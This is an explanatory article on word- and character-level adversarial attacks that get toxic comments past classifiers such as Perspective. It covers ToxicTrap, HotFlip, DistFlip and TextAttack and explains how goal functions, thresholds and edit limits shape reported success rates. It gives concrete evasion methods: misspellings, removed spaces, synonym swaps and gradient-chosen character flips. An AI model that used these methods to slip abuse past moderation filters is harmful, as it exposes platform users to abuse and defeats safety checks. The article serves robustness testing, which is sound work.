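# Word and character attacks on toxicity classifiers: how they search, and what their success rates mean

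## What the attacks do and what a tester needs to know first

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores or labels text for abusive content. The term also covers detectors of hate speech and offensive language. Publishers and platforms use these classifiers to flag comments for removal or moderator review, and developers of language models use them to filter training data and grade their models' output. The best-known one is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) puts its peak load at 500 million requests a day.

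People who post abuse sometimes try to get it past a toxicity classifier by misspelling an insult or picking a less familiar one. A program can do this much faster, changing a few letters or words in an abusive comment at a time until the classifier labels it harmless. Researchers call this an attack even when the person running it owns the classifier and wants to find its weak spots before anyone else does.

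### From comment to score to verdict

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe an early classifier in *Ex Machina*. They took comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and had at least ten people judge whether each one contained a personal attack. Their model broke each comment into short runs of characters and learned from the judgments which runs tend to occur in attacks. It then gave each new comment a score between 0 and 1. Newer classifiers replace the character counts with a large neural network, but they still output a score like this, or one for each type of abuse.

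The meaning of a classifier's score depends on its training labels. Suppose 7 of 10 annotators judged a comment to be an attack. If the trainer keeps the label at 0.7, the score predicts the share of annotators who would object, but if the trainer rounds it up to 1, the score predicts the probability that a majority would. People often read Perspective's scores as the share who would object. For example, *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes 0.7 to mean that 7 people in 10 would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading, saying that the score tracks neither severity nor agreement among annotators, and that Jigsaw normalised it against a set that was half toxic and half benign, unlike real comment sections. A tester is better off using such scores only to rank comments unless someone has checked them against human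 votes.

A classifier flags a comment when its score reaches a chosen threshold. Wulczyn and colleagues set theirs at 0.425, where false alarms equaled misses, so the model flagged as many comments as the annotators did. At that threshold, 63 percent of the flagged comments were attacks, and the model caught 63 percent of all attacks. It missed more than a third of them even though nobody was trying to hide them. The threshold also determines whether an edit succeeds. An edit that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.45 fails against a threshold of 0.425 but succeeds against one of 0.5.

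### What counts as an adversarial example

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example for this task as a modified text that keeps the abusive language of the original but gets a much lower toxicity score. When a threshold turns the score into a verdict, the definition becomes stricter: the verdict must change from toxic to benign, while a human reader would still judge the edited text as they judged the original, called the seed text.

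The second condition is that human readers must still find the altered text toxic. If a program replaces "idiot" with "neighbour", the classifier's verdict changes, as it should, because the insult is gone. Hosseini and colleagues contrast their problem with software that disguises a writer's gender, which can succeed by misleading human readers along with the classifier. An attack on a toxicity classifier has to mislead the classifier alone. The program running the attack has no access to human readers, so it has to use rough substitutes for their judgment.

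### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software framework for attacks on language models, splits every attack into four parts. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. The transformation is the set of allowed edits, such as swapping two letters or substituting a synonym. The constraints, which stand in for the human reader, reject edits that change the text too much. The search method chooses which of the remaining edits to try and in what order.

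Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, the paper that introduced the attack ToxicTrap, write the same scheme as a search problem. Let $F$ be the classifier, $x$ the seed text and $T$ the transformation. The program looks for an edited text

$$x' = T(x, \Delta x) \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x) \neq \text{benign}, \quad F(x') = \text{benign},$$

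with every constraint $C_i(x, x')$ satisfied. Here $\Delta x$ stands for the particular edit.

Their own example is the phrase "The village idiot." With synonym swaps as the only allowed edits, the attack runs roughly like this:

1. The program submits the seed text. The classifier gives it a toxicity of 92.8 percent, so there is a correct verdict to overturn.
2. It replaces each word in turn with a placeholder that the classifier does not know, submits the result, and notes how far the score moves. This is word importance ranking. One would expect "idiot" to come out on top.
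3. It collects substitutes for "idiot", say the 20 nearest words in a table that places words of similar meaning close together. It drops any that are not nouns, and any that shift the meaning of the whole phrase too far according to a separate model of sentence similarity.
4. It submits the phrases that are left and checks each answer against the goal function. In the published example, a different insulting noun brought the score down to 0.066 percent.

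If no substitute had been enough, the program would have kept the one that helped most and moved on to the next word.

The example also shows how loosely a constraint can be applied. Bespalov and colleagues list a cap of 10 percent on the share of changed words, but the swap changes one word in three, or 33 percent. It can pass only if the cap rounds up to a whole word or did not apply here.

The scheme helps in reading papers because attacks with different names often differ in only one or two parts. Morris and colleagues catalogue 16 attacks, and half of them use the same search method, a greedy pass through the words in order of importance.

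### What the tester can see

Attacks also differ in the access they need to the classifier. With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how fast and in which direction the output would change if the input changed slightly. HotFlip uses those gradients to choose its edits.

A tester with score access sees the classifier's numerical score for each query (one submitted text) but not its weights. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and TextFooler, which replaces them with synonyms, both use score access.

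With decision-only (hard-label) access, the tester sees only "toxic" or "benign". An edit that almost changes the label looks the same as one that comes nowhere close, so the tester lacks the signal used in the walk-through above.

A transfer attack edits texts to fool one model and then submits them to another. It needs very little access to the second model, but it works only to the extent that both models make the same mistakes.

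Older papers use "transfer" in other senses. Hosseini and colleagues use it to mean that a misspelling that works in one phrase tends to work in others. In work on hate speech, it often means that a classifier trained on one dataset still works on another.

Someone who runs the classifier can test at any of these levels, but should choose one based on what an outsider could see, because a service that displays its scores gives an attacker more information than one that only removes the comment.

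### The success rate

The figure that most papers report is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{attempted attacks}}$$

To interpret an attack's success rate, a tester needs to know which texts were attacked. Researchers usually attack only texts that the classifier first got right, because an abusive comment that already passes needs no editing. In one test by Bespalov and colleagues, the classifier correctly flagged 59.76 percent of the toxic comments, and the attack succeeded on 99.27 percent of those. The 99 percent success rate therefore leaves out the roughly 40 percent of toxic comments that the classifier had missed before the attack began.

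### The two datasets behind most figures

Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments grew out of work by Wulczyn and colleagues, who labelled 115,737 comments for personal attacks. Fewer than 1 percent of comments in a random sample were attacks, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked, which raised the overall share to 11.7 percent. Jigsaw later released a version labelled for toxicity and used it in a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle. TensorFlow's catalogue lists that release as *wikipedia toxicity subtypes*, with 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments. Each comment has a yes-or-no label, decided by majority vote, for toxicity and for subtypes such as insult and threat.

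"Jigsaw" on a results table can refer to data from more than one competition. Bespalov and colleagues describe their Jigsaw set as data from Jigsaw's Wikipedia comment competition, but they count about 1.85 million texts, more than eight times the size of that release, and list a label for sexually explicit content that the Wikipedia set lacks. Judging by size and labels, the ToxicTrap figures probably come from Jigsaw's second competition, on unintended bias, whose training set has 1.8 million rows according to Packt's *What is in the data?*.

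The offensive-tweet set comes from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms from a crowd-sourced lexicon of hate speech, sampled 25,000 tweets, and had at least three people label each one as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Of the 24,802 tweets that received a majority label, 5 percent were hate speech, 76 percent were offensive and 16.6 percent were neither.

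This makes the tweet dataset close to the reverse of the Wikipedia data. Few of the tweets are benign, and even those were included because they contain a word from the lexicon, such as "bird". A classifier trained on them sees very little ordinary conversation and so learns from a narrow range of benign text. That may partly explain why ToxicTrap's recommended settings succeeded on 72 percent of attempts here, compared with 99 percent on the Jigsaw data. The two classifiers also had different architectures and numbers of classes, so we can't attribute the gap to the dataset alone.

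### Edits by hand, then by rule

The first attack on a toxicity classifier to draw much notice was done by hand. In February 2017, soon after Jigsaw put up a demonstration page for Perspective, Hosseini and colleagues took nine sample phrases from the page, mostly mild political insults. They altered the insulting words by adding stray punctuation or spaces, doubling a letter, or swapping two letters. The toxicity scores fell from between 79 and 91 percent to between 2 and 20 percent.

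The paper doesn't report a success rate, and its nine examples can't supply one because they are all chosen successes. It does report that Perspective held up fairly well against random misspellings. The edits that worked came from trying a change, checking the score, and trying again.

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) used fixed rules to edit whole test sets, whereas the earlier work edited nine phrases by hand. They ran six kinds of edit against seven classifiers. Two kinds changed words (by adding typos or replacing letters with digits), two changed word boundaries (by adding or removing spaces), and two added harmless words at the end of the text.

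The damage depended mostly on how a classifier reads text. A word-based model looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary, so a misspelt insult becomes an unknown word, and a comment without spaces becomes one long unknown word. Removing the spaces reduced all five word-based models to an F1 score of 0.01 or less on the hateful class. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that the model flags; 1 is perfect.) The two character-based models fell only from 0.75 to about 0.55, and extra spaces did not hurt them. These F1 scores can't be converted to success rates without the underlying counts, because F1 also reflects false alarms and the hateful texts that the model missed before the attack.

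Gröndahl and colleagues also repeated the 2017 edits on Perspective. Phrases that had once scored between 0.02 and 0.20 scored between 0.38 and 0.94, evidently because Jigsaw had updated the model. A new attack that removed the spaces and added one friendly word still brought all nine phrases below 0.40, the threshold under which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic.

A robustness figure applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a list of changes, so it is often impossible to say which version a figure describes. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rerun these tests.

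### What a search adds

A fixed rule makes the same kind of edit regardless of the classifier's output. If the typo lands on a word that hardly affected the score, the attempt fails and the rule provides no other edit to try. A search uses the classifier's output to choose the next edit. Hosseini and colleagues did this manually, and the programs in the rest of this literature do it systematically.

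The attacks cannot try every possible version of a text. A 20-word tweet with 20 possible substitutes per word has $21^{20}$ versions, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$, because each word can stay or change in 20 ways. The greedy search from the walk-through needs at most 421 queries for the same tweet: one for the seed text, 20 to rank the words, and 400 to try every substitute once. It usually stops much sooner. Bespalov and colleagues counted an average of 48 or 49 queries per text on each of their three classifiers, using their recommended settings, which allow misspellings as well as synonyms.

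Those queries are also a weakness of the method. Hosseini and colleagues suggested that a platform could temporarily block a user after several comments in a row fail the threshold. This would slow down anyone searching for a working edit through a live comment box, but it would not stop a fixed edit that works the first time.

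## Setting the goal, the threshold and the limits on edits

Before the search starts, the tester decides what counts as success, what score it requires, and how much of the text the program may change. These choices affect the attack's success rate, so two testers can run the same search on the same classifier and report very different figures. According to TextAttack's documentation, a higher success rate may only reflect "a less restrictive search space" when the constraints differ.

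### Choosing the goal function

TextFooler and DeepWordBug are attacks on text classifiers in general. The usual goal for such attacks is any wrong label. If $y$ is the correct label of the seed text $x$, the attack succeeds when

$$F(x') \neq y.$$

This works for a classifier with two classes, as long as the tester attacks only toxic texts, because the only wrong label is then "benign". But with three classes, as in the offensive-tweet data, a tweet that moves from "hate speech" to "offensive" counts as a success, although a platform that removes both will still remove it. A tweet that moves from "offensive" to "hate speech" also counts, although the change leaves the poster worse off. This second kind of change could easily inflate the success rate, since 1,897 of the 2,042 toxic tweets in Bespalov and colleagues' test set are labeled "offensive".

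If the tester also attacks benign texts, the any-wrong-label goal counts false alarms as successes too. For *TaeBench*, a collection of edited toxic texts, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) searched for false alarms separately, looking for edits that made the classifier flag benign comments. A platform should know about such errors, but they don't help anyone post abuse.

A poster wants the comment to stay up, so the matching goal is to change the classifier's prediction from toxic to benign. ToxicTrap's search uses this goal, requiring $F(x) \neq b$ and $F(x') = b$, where $b$ is the benign class.

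The goal function guides the search as well as defining success, so running an any-wrong-label attack and discarding the successes that did not end in "benign" doesn't give the same result as running a toxic-to-benign attack. With the any-wrong-label goal, TextAttack ranks each candidate text by how far the correct label's score has fallen, regardless of which other label gained. The search may therefore stop at "offensive" when a few more edits would have reached "benign". With the toxic-to-benign goal, the search favours edits that raise the benign score.

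Some classifiers can give a text several labels at once. The multilabel classifier that Bespalov and colleagues attacked has six: benign, obscene, identity attack, insult, threat and sexually explicit. Each label has its own score, so "benign" and "obscene" can both be on. The goal therefore has to cover all of them. Write $F_b$ for the benign label, $F_t$ for a toxic label and $\mathbf{T}$ for the set of toxic labels, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The attack succeeds when

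$$F_b(x) = 0, \qquad F_b(x') = 1, \qquad F_t(x') = 0 \ \text{ for every } t \in \mathbf{T}.$$

To guide the search, Bespalov and colleagues add up how close each label is to where it should be. If $p$ stands for a label's score between 0 and 1, the sum is

$$s(x') = p_b(x') + \sum_{t \in \mathbf{T}} \bigl(1 - p_t(x')\bigr).$$

Suppose a comment starts with scores of 0.04 for benign, 0.95 for insult, 0.70 for obscene and 0.02 for each of the other three labels. Its sum is 3.33 out of a possible 6. Replacing one word raises benign to 0.55 and lowers insult to 0.30 and obscene to 0.60. The sum rises to 4.59, so the search keeps the edit. But the classifier still labels the comment obscene, so the attack has not yet succeeded and the program has to edit another word.

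Many classifiers have no benign label and only score types of abuse. For those, the goal is to get the classifier to assign no toxic label, or at least none that the platform acts on. A platform might delete hate speech but only hide offensive comments. A poster there benefits if an edit changes a comment's label from hate speech to offensive, because the comment is hidden instead of deleted. The tester can count those cases separately.

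### Setting the threshold

An attack that lowers a comment's score from 0.90 to 0.67 succeeds if the platform flags texts above 0.7 and fails if it flags texts above 0.5.

Attack software comes with a default threshold. Bespalov and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for each label of their multilabel classifier. For a classifier with two classes, TextAttack goes by whichever label scores higher, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. If a platform flags comments at 0.7 and the tester keeps the default, a comment that scores 0.67 after the attack will count as a failure, and the tester will understate how much abuse gets through. If the platform flags at 0.425, as Wulczyn and colleagues' model did, the tester will overstate it. TextAttack has an optional setting that lets the tester choose the score the correct label must fall below.

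With three classes, the highest score can be well below 0.5. A tweet with scores of 0.40 for benign, 0.35 for offensive and 0.25 for hate speech is classified as benign, although its two toxic scores add up to 0.60. This seems to happen in practice, since Bespalov and colleagues print some tweets from successful attacks with scores of 0.474 and 0.477. If those are scores for the benign class, as the goal function suggests, the two toxic classes together still had more than half of the probability, and a platform that flagged tweets with a combined toxic score above 0.5 would have caught them.

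The threshold also affects which texts the tester attacks. A toxic comment that scores 0.62 is a seed text at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 the classifier already misses it, so the tester leaves it out of the denominator of the success rate.

A tester who wants to compare thresholds should run the attack at the lowest one and record the lowest score each text reached. That record also gives the results for each higher threshold, once the tester removes the texts that started below it. Results from a higher threshold can't be used for a lower one, because a search that stops at 0.67 doesn't show whether another edit would have reached 0.45.

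### Limiting the edits

Each constraint measures something simpler than meaning, and so each lets some bad edits through.

**Share of words changed.** If the program changes $m$ of the $n$ words in a text, the rule is $m/n \le r$. ToxicTrap caps the share at 10 percent, so $r = 0.1$. The rule counts every word equally, although the insult is often a single word.

The share of words changed can also serve as a result. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) take a higher share to mean a more robust classifier, because the attack had to change more words to fool it.

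**Edit distance.** The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It suits misspellings, but it doesn't account for meaning. Swapping two neighbouring letters in "idiot" and changing the word to "idol" both give a distance of 2, although the first leaves the insult recognisable and the second turns it into a compliment. The limit can also be very loose. Bespalov and colleagues' adaptation of DeepWordBug requires a distance below 30, so an edit could replace all 18 characters of "The village idiot." and stay within the limit.

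**Vector similarity.** A language model can represent a word or a sentence as a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the usual measures are

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}, \qquad \text{angular}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{\arccos\bigl(\cos(u,v)\bigr)}{\pi}.$$

Cosine similarity and angular similarity both equal 1 when two vectors point the same way. When the vectors are at right angles, cosine similarity is 0 but angular similarity is 0.5, so thresholds on the two scales are not interchangeable. ToxicTrap requires an angular similarity of at least 0.84 between sentences, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88. This is noticeably stricter than the cosine threshold of 0.8 in TextAttack's version of TextBugger, which uses the same sentence model.

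Bespalov and colleagues probably took their threshold of 0.84 from an error in the original TextFooler program. According to a comment in TextAttack's code for TextFooler, the program was meant to require a similarity of 0.5 but left out the division by $\pi$, so its real threshold was $1 - 0.5/\pi$, or about 0.841. The same code also corrects the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute, which the TextFooler paper gives as 0.7 but the released program set to 0.5.

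Sentence similarity can stay high when a neutral word replaces one insulting word, because the vector summarises the whole text and the other words have not changed. TextAttack's TextFooler compares only a 15-word window around the edit, and it compares each new version with the one before it, not with the seed text, so several small shifts can add up to a large one. For texts shorter than 15 words, it skips the check and TextAttack records a perfect similarity of 1. Many tweets are that short. Bespalov and colleagues don't say whether ToxicTrap also skips the check for short texts.

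**Part-of-speech match.** A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, though TextFooler also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The rule helps keep the text grammatical and reduces the number of queries. When Bespalov and colleagues added it to ToxicTrap, the average on the multilabel classifier fell from 57 to 49 queries per text. The rule does little to preserve meaning, since "idiot" and "neighbour" are both nouns.

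**Protected words** are words the program may not change, usually common function words. TextFooler's list includes "not", "never" and "you", so the attack can't remove a negation or redirect an insult from the reader to someone else. The list doesn't cover insults, and protecting them would rule out most of the edits a poster would try. TextAttack also lets a tester protect chosen phrases. This could be useful for hate speech, where replacing the name of the targeted group may remove what made the text hateful.

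These rules can fail even when used together. Zhu and colleagues print two failures from ToxicTrap's attacks. In one, a comment called a website's users "idiots" who displayed their "stupidity", and the attack changed those words to "organisations" and "achievements". In the other, "incompetent idiots" became "capable geeks". Each replacement kept the part of speech but removed the insult, so the classifier correctly labelled both edited texts benign. The program still counted them as successes, and only a check of the meaning, ideally by human readers, would remove them. Both comments have fewer than 15 words, so the sentence check may never have run on them.

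### Short texts and ToxicTrap's 10 percent limit

A percentage limit is hard to apply to short texts, because changing one word in a five-word tweet changes 20 percent of it. A strict 10 percent limit would forbid any edit to a text of fewer than ten words, so attack programs relax it, and how they do so can matter more than the percentage.

ToxicTrap has a stated limit of 10 percent, but Bespalov and colleagues report that it changed an average of 18.8 to 24.1 percent of the words in tweets, depending on the search method. On the longer Jigsaw comments, it changed an average of 6.7 to 8.8 percent. In their appendix, they note that the tweets are much shorter but don't explain how the attack exceeded its limit.

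ToxicTrap is built with TextAttack, whose code contains two likely explanations. In TextAttack's *Max Perturb Words Constraints*, the program multiplies the number of words by the limit and rounds up, so the attack is always allowed to change at least one word. That would account for the swap in "The village idiot". A second version of the limit also rounds up, but it lets the attack change at least a set number of words whatever the percentage. That number is one by default, but TextAttack's *A2T*, the code for a synonym attack that shares an author with ToxicTrap, sets it to four.

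The table gives the most that each rule permits under a 10 percent limit.

| Words in the text | Rounded up | Rounded up, with a minimum of four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 word (20%) | 4 words (80%) |
| 10 | 1 word (10%) | 4 words (40%) |
| 11 | 2 words (18%) | 4 words (36%) |
| 15 | 2 words (13%) | 4 words (27%) |
| 20 | 2 words (10%) | 4 words (20%) |
| 40 | 4 words (10%) | 4 words (10%) |

Rounding alone is unlikely to explain this. In texts of six words or more, it never allows a share above 18.2 percent, so an average of 24 percent would require very many tweets of five words or fewer. Of the eight tweets that Bespalov and colleagues print as examples, seven have at least nine words, though a few selected examples are weak evidence. A later result in the same paper is harder to explain by rounding. After they retrained the tweet classifier on adversarial examples, the average share rose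 as high as 33 percent. If rounding were the only exception to the limit, the texts behind that average would have to be about three words long.

A minimum of several words fits better. The attack could then change three or four words in a ten-word tweet, and would need to do so more often against a classifier that had become harder to fool. The "capable geeks" comment also supports this, because the attack changed two of its nine words and rounding up would have allowed only one. Bespalov and colleagues describe the limit in their adapted version of A2T simply as 10 percent, although TextAttack's standard version also has a minimum. They may have shortened the description of ToxicTrap's limit in the same way. But they don't say which version of the limit they used, and the variant that produced the nine-word example may have had different settings, so a minimum of four remains a guess.

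Whatever the cause, ToxicTrap's 72 percent success rate on tweets with the recommended settings does not measure how often attacks succeed when they can change at most a tenth of each text. Someone running a similar test on short comments can avoid the problem by setting the limit as a whole number of words, which TextAttack also supports. The number has to suit the length of the texts. Meng and colleagues let one of their attacks replace up to 20 words in news, reviews and encyclopedia entries, a limit that would allow every word of a typical tweet to be replaced.

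## Searching with gradients: HotFlip

A tester who has the classifier's weights can use the gradient to roughly estimate each edit's effect, and so find a good edit without submitting every possible one. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses these estimates to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time. It replaces, inserts or deletes single characters until the classifier gives the wrong label.

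### Estimating the effect of one flip

A character-level classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for that character is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing a character $a$ with a character $b$, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, changes the 1 at $a$ to 0 and the 0 at $b$ to 1.

The attack tries to raise the classifier's loss $J$, which measures how badly the output fits the correct label. For a toxic comment the usual loss is $J = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the toxicity score, so the loss rises as the score falls. Running the classifier on a text is a forward pass. A backward pass then works back through the network and computes the gradient, which has one slope for every symbol at every position. The slope $\partial J / \partial x_i^{(b)}$ shows how fast the loss would change if the number for symbol $b$ at position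 $i$ rose slightly. A flip raises the number at $b$ by 1 and lowers the number at $a$ by 1, so its estimated effect is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

HotFlip computes this difference for every position and every symbol and chooses the largest.

Take the word "clown", and suppose that the only replacement letters are "b", "e" and "x". The slopes in this table are invented.

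| Current letter | Slope at current letter | Slope at "b" | Slope at "e" | Slope at "x" | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 (x) |
| l | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 (x) |
| o | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 (b) |
| w | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 (b) |
| n | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 (e) |

HotFlip replaces the "o" with a "b" because that flip has the largest estimated gain in loss, 0.4 − (−0.7) = 1.1. Replacing the "w" with a "b" gains only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, although 0.6 is the highest slope. If the comment scored 0.90 before the edit, its loss was 0.105. The estimated new loss is 1.205, which corresponds to a score of about 0.30.

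In their main tests, Ebrahimi and colleagues also rejected any flip that produced a word in the classifier's vocabulary. This rule would stop the program from removing an insult by turning "clown" into "crown".

### What the estimate saves

A 200-character comment written in a 96-symbol alphabet has 200 × 95 = 19,000 possible flips. Measuring the effect of every flip takes 19,000 forward passes, while HotFlip estimates them all from one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so HotFlip is about 6,000 times faster.

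One flip is often not enough, and the slopes change after each edit, so the program has to compute them again. A greedy search keeps only the best text at each step. HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the best $b$ texts, extends each of them by one more edit, and again keeps the best $b$ of the results. It ranks a text by the sum of the estimated gains along the way. For three edits, that sum is

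$$G_1 + G_2 + G_3.$$

The program estimates the gain $G_1$ on the seed text, $G_2$ on the text after the first edit, and $G_3$ on the text after the first two edits. An edit that looks second-best at the start can therefore stay in the search long enough to turn out better than the one that looked best.

Ebrahimi and colleagues set the beam width to 10 and let the program change up to 10 percent of the characters, or 20 characters in a 200-character comment. For a comment of that length, the search takes at most about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. The same search would take about 3.8 million forward passes if it measured the effect of each possible change instead of estimating it from gradients.

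### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip represents each word with a fixed number of character positions, so it treats an insertion as a series of flips that shift the later letters one position to the right. Inserting an "x" after the "c" of "clown" takes five flips: "l" becomes "x", "o" becomes "l", "w" becomes "o", "n" becomes "w", and the empty position after the word becomes "n". A deletion works the same way but shifts the later letters to the left.

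An edit made of many flips adds up many differences, so its total isn't directly comparable with that of a single flip. HotFlip therefore divides the total for $N$ flips by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the vector that describes the edit. The insertion in "clown" then ranks equally with a single flip if its total is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as large. In the published tests, about 80 percent of the edits were plain flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

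### Where the estimate goes wrong

The slope describes very small changes to the input, but a flip changes an input all the way from 0 to 1. If the slope changes along the way, the estimate will be off. In the example, replacing "o" with "b" was estimated to bring the score down to 0.30, but the real score might be 0.70. Replacing "l" with "x", which ranked lower, might bring it down to 0.45. A greedy search would then keep the worse edit. The estimates are probably even less reliable for insertions near the start of a word, since these change many inputs at once.

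A classifier can also have gradients that point to the wrong words. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes sentiment classifiers altered to have such gradients. Replacing one token (a word or part of a word) changed the original model's prediction for 31.7 percent of the texts. One altered model drew HotFlip to the first token of the text, and a similar share of texts then needed two replacements. Another caused HotFlip to waste its first edits on common function words.

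A low success rate for HotFlip therefore doesn't show that a classifier is robust. The tester should also run a search that measures real scores, even when the weights are available.

### HotFlip's own tests

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that detects news topics rather than abuse. It sorted AG News items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, and any wrong topic counted as a success for the attack. With flips only, the attack succeeded on 98.16 percent of attempts. In a separate run on a tenth of the test set, with insertions and deletions also allowed, it changed an average of 4.18 percent of the characters, or about 8 in a 200-character text. It still caused a misclassification on more than 90 percent of the items when the wrong topic had to reach a confidence of 0.9.

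Retraining the classifier on flipped texts with the correct labels lowered the success rate to 69.32 percent. To save time, HotFlip built those training texts by making all the best-ranked flips at once, without beam search, so the attack used in the test was stronger than the one used in training.

The edits reduced human accuracy only slightly. Crowd workers labelled 300 original items and 300 edited items that had fooled the classifier, with median accuracy of 87.49 percent on the originals and 85.71 percent on the edited items. This result may not carry over to abuse, because a reader can recognise a sports report even when several words are damaged, while an insult often depends on a single word.

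HotFlip's success rate is high even though Gröndahl and colleagues found that character-based models withstood typos and missing spaces better than word-based ones. Gröndahl's team made edits by fixed rules, while HotFlip searches for the letter that does the most damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that such letters exist because a character-level model builds a vector for each word from its letters, so one wrong letter can move that vector close to an unrelated word. After they inserted an exclamation mark into "past", the nearest words included "pasturing" and "pasture".

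HotFlip can also replace whole words, using one-hot vectors for words instead of characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a classifier that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. The new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one and have a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. They did not replace function words or swap a word for another form of itself. Under these limits, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, or 2 percent of the sentences the classifier had labeled correctly.

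The version of HotFlip in the TextAttack software package is the word-level one, according to Morris and colleagues. It uses a beam of 10, changes at most two words, and applies a cosine threshold of 0.8 and a part-of-speech check. A low success rate from this version would be consistent with the 2 percent above, and it wouldn't show how well the classifier handles misspellings.

### HotFlip on a toxicity classifier

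In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) ran the character version on toxic comments. They trained a character-level network on the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's first competition, using only the "toxic" label. The network reached an AUC of 96.5 percent, meaning it scored a random toxic comment above a random benign one 96.5 percent of the time. They then counted how many flips each attack needed, without insertions or deletions, before the classifier no longer labeled a toxic comment toxic.

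| Attack | Flips per comment | Flips per comment, leaving out repeated profanity | Time per comment (DistFlip+ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |
| DistFlip-10 | 7.5 | 2.27 | 1.48 |
| DistFlip-5 | 8.6 | 2.30 | 1.7 |
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | not given |
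| Attention | 70.6 | 36.09 | not given |

HotFlip with a beam of 10 needed an average of 4.5 character flips to fool the classifier on a toxic comment, while random flipping needed 56. This is the clearest evidence that the gradient finds the characters that matter. These averages can't be converted to a success rate under a fixed limit on flips, because that rate depends on how many comments fell within the limit.

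The averages also combine two very different groups of comments. About 15 percent consisted mostly of repeated profanity, which takes many flips because each repetition has to be disguised. On the rest, the greedy search needed an average of 2.24 flips and the beam of 10 needed 2.16, so the beam made almost no difference. These figures imply that on the repetitive comments the greedy search needed about 79 flips and the beam of 10 about 18. A tester whose comments contain little repetition can save time with a narrow beam.

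Gil and colleagues wrote a variant called HotFlip+ because the gradient estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct". HotFlip+ uses the estimate to discard weak flips, then runs the classifier on the rest and uses the measured toxicity to choose which texts to keep. With a beam of 3 texts, it needed fewer flips than ordinary HotFlip did with a beam of 10, so some of ordinary HotFlip's flips must have been poor choices. HotFlip+ took almost three times as long per comment because of the extra forward passes.

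The attention row comes from a method that takes less computation. Many neural networks compute attention weights, which determine how much each part of the text contributes to the result. Gil and colleagues flipped the character with the highest weight to a random symbol, and this attack did worse than flipping characters at random.

### Training a network to imitate HotFlip

The three DistFlip attacks use a neural network separate from the classifier to predict HotFlip's next flip from the text alone, so they don't compute gradients when they attack. To create training data, Gil and colleagues ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier's toxicity score fell below 0.15, and saved every step. Each training example paired the text before a flip with the flip's position and the new symbol. Training used 46,000 to 64,000 of these examples. DistFlip-5 learned from HotFlip with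 a beam of 5, DistFlip-10 from HotFlip with a beam of 10, and DistFlip+ from HotFlip+.

DistFlip+ needed 5.05 flips per comment, close to the 4.5 of HotFlip with a beam of 10, and was about 39 times as fast. At the reported 12 milliseconds per flip, DistFlip+ took about 0.06 seconds per comment, compared with about 2.3 seconds for HotFlip. The speedup matters less to someone testing their own classifier, because HotFlip would still take only about 40 minutes to attack a thousand comments on a graphics card from 2017.

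The imitation network is more useful when the attacker can't access the target classifier's weights. Gil and colleagues drew 136 toxic comments at random from their validation set and edited them with DistFlip+ until their own classifier's score fell below 0.5. They then submitted the edited comments to Perspective. The edits, an average of 5 flips per comment, lowered the average Perspective score from 0.9 to 0.67.

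Gil and colleagues sorted Perspective's scores into three bands: toxic above 0.7, non-toxic below 0.3, and uncertain in between. The edited text left the toxic band in 42 percent of cases, or about 57 comments. They describe these comments as misclassified, but the count includes those that only became uncertain, so even a drop from 0.71 to 0.69 would count.

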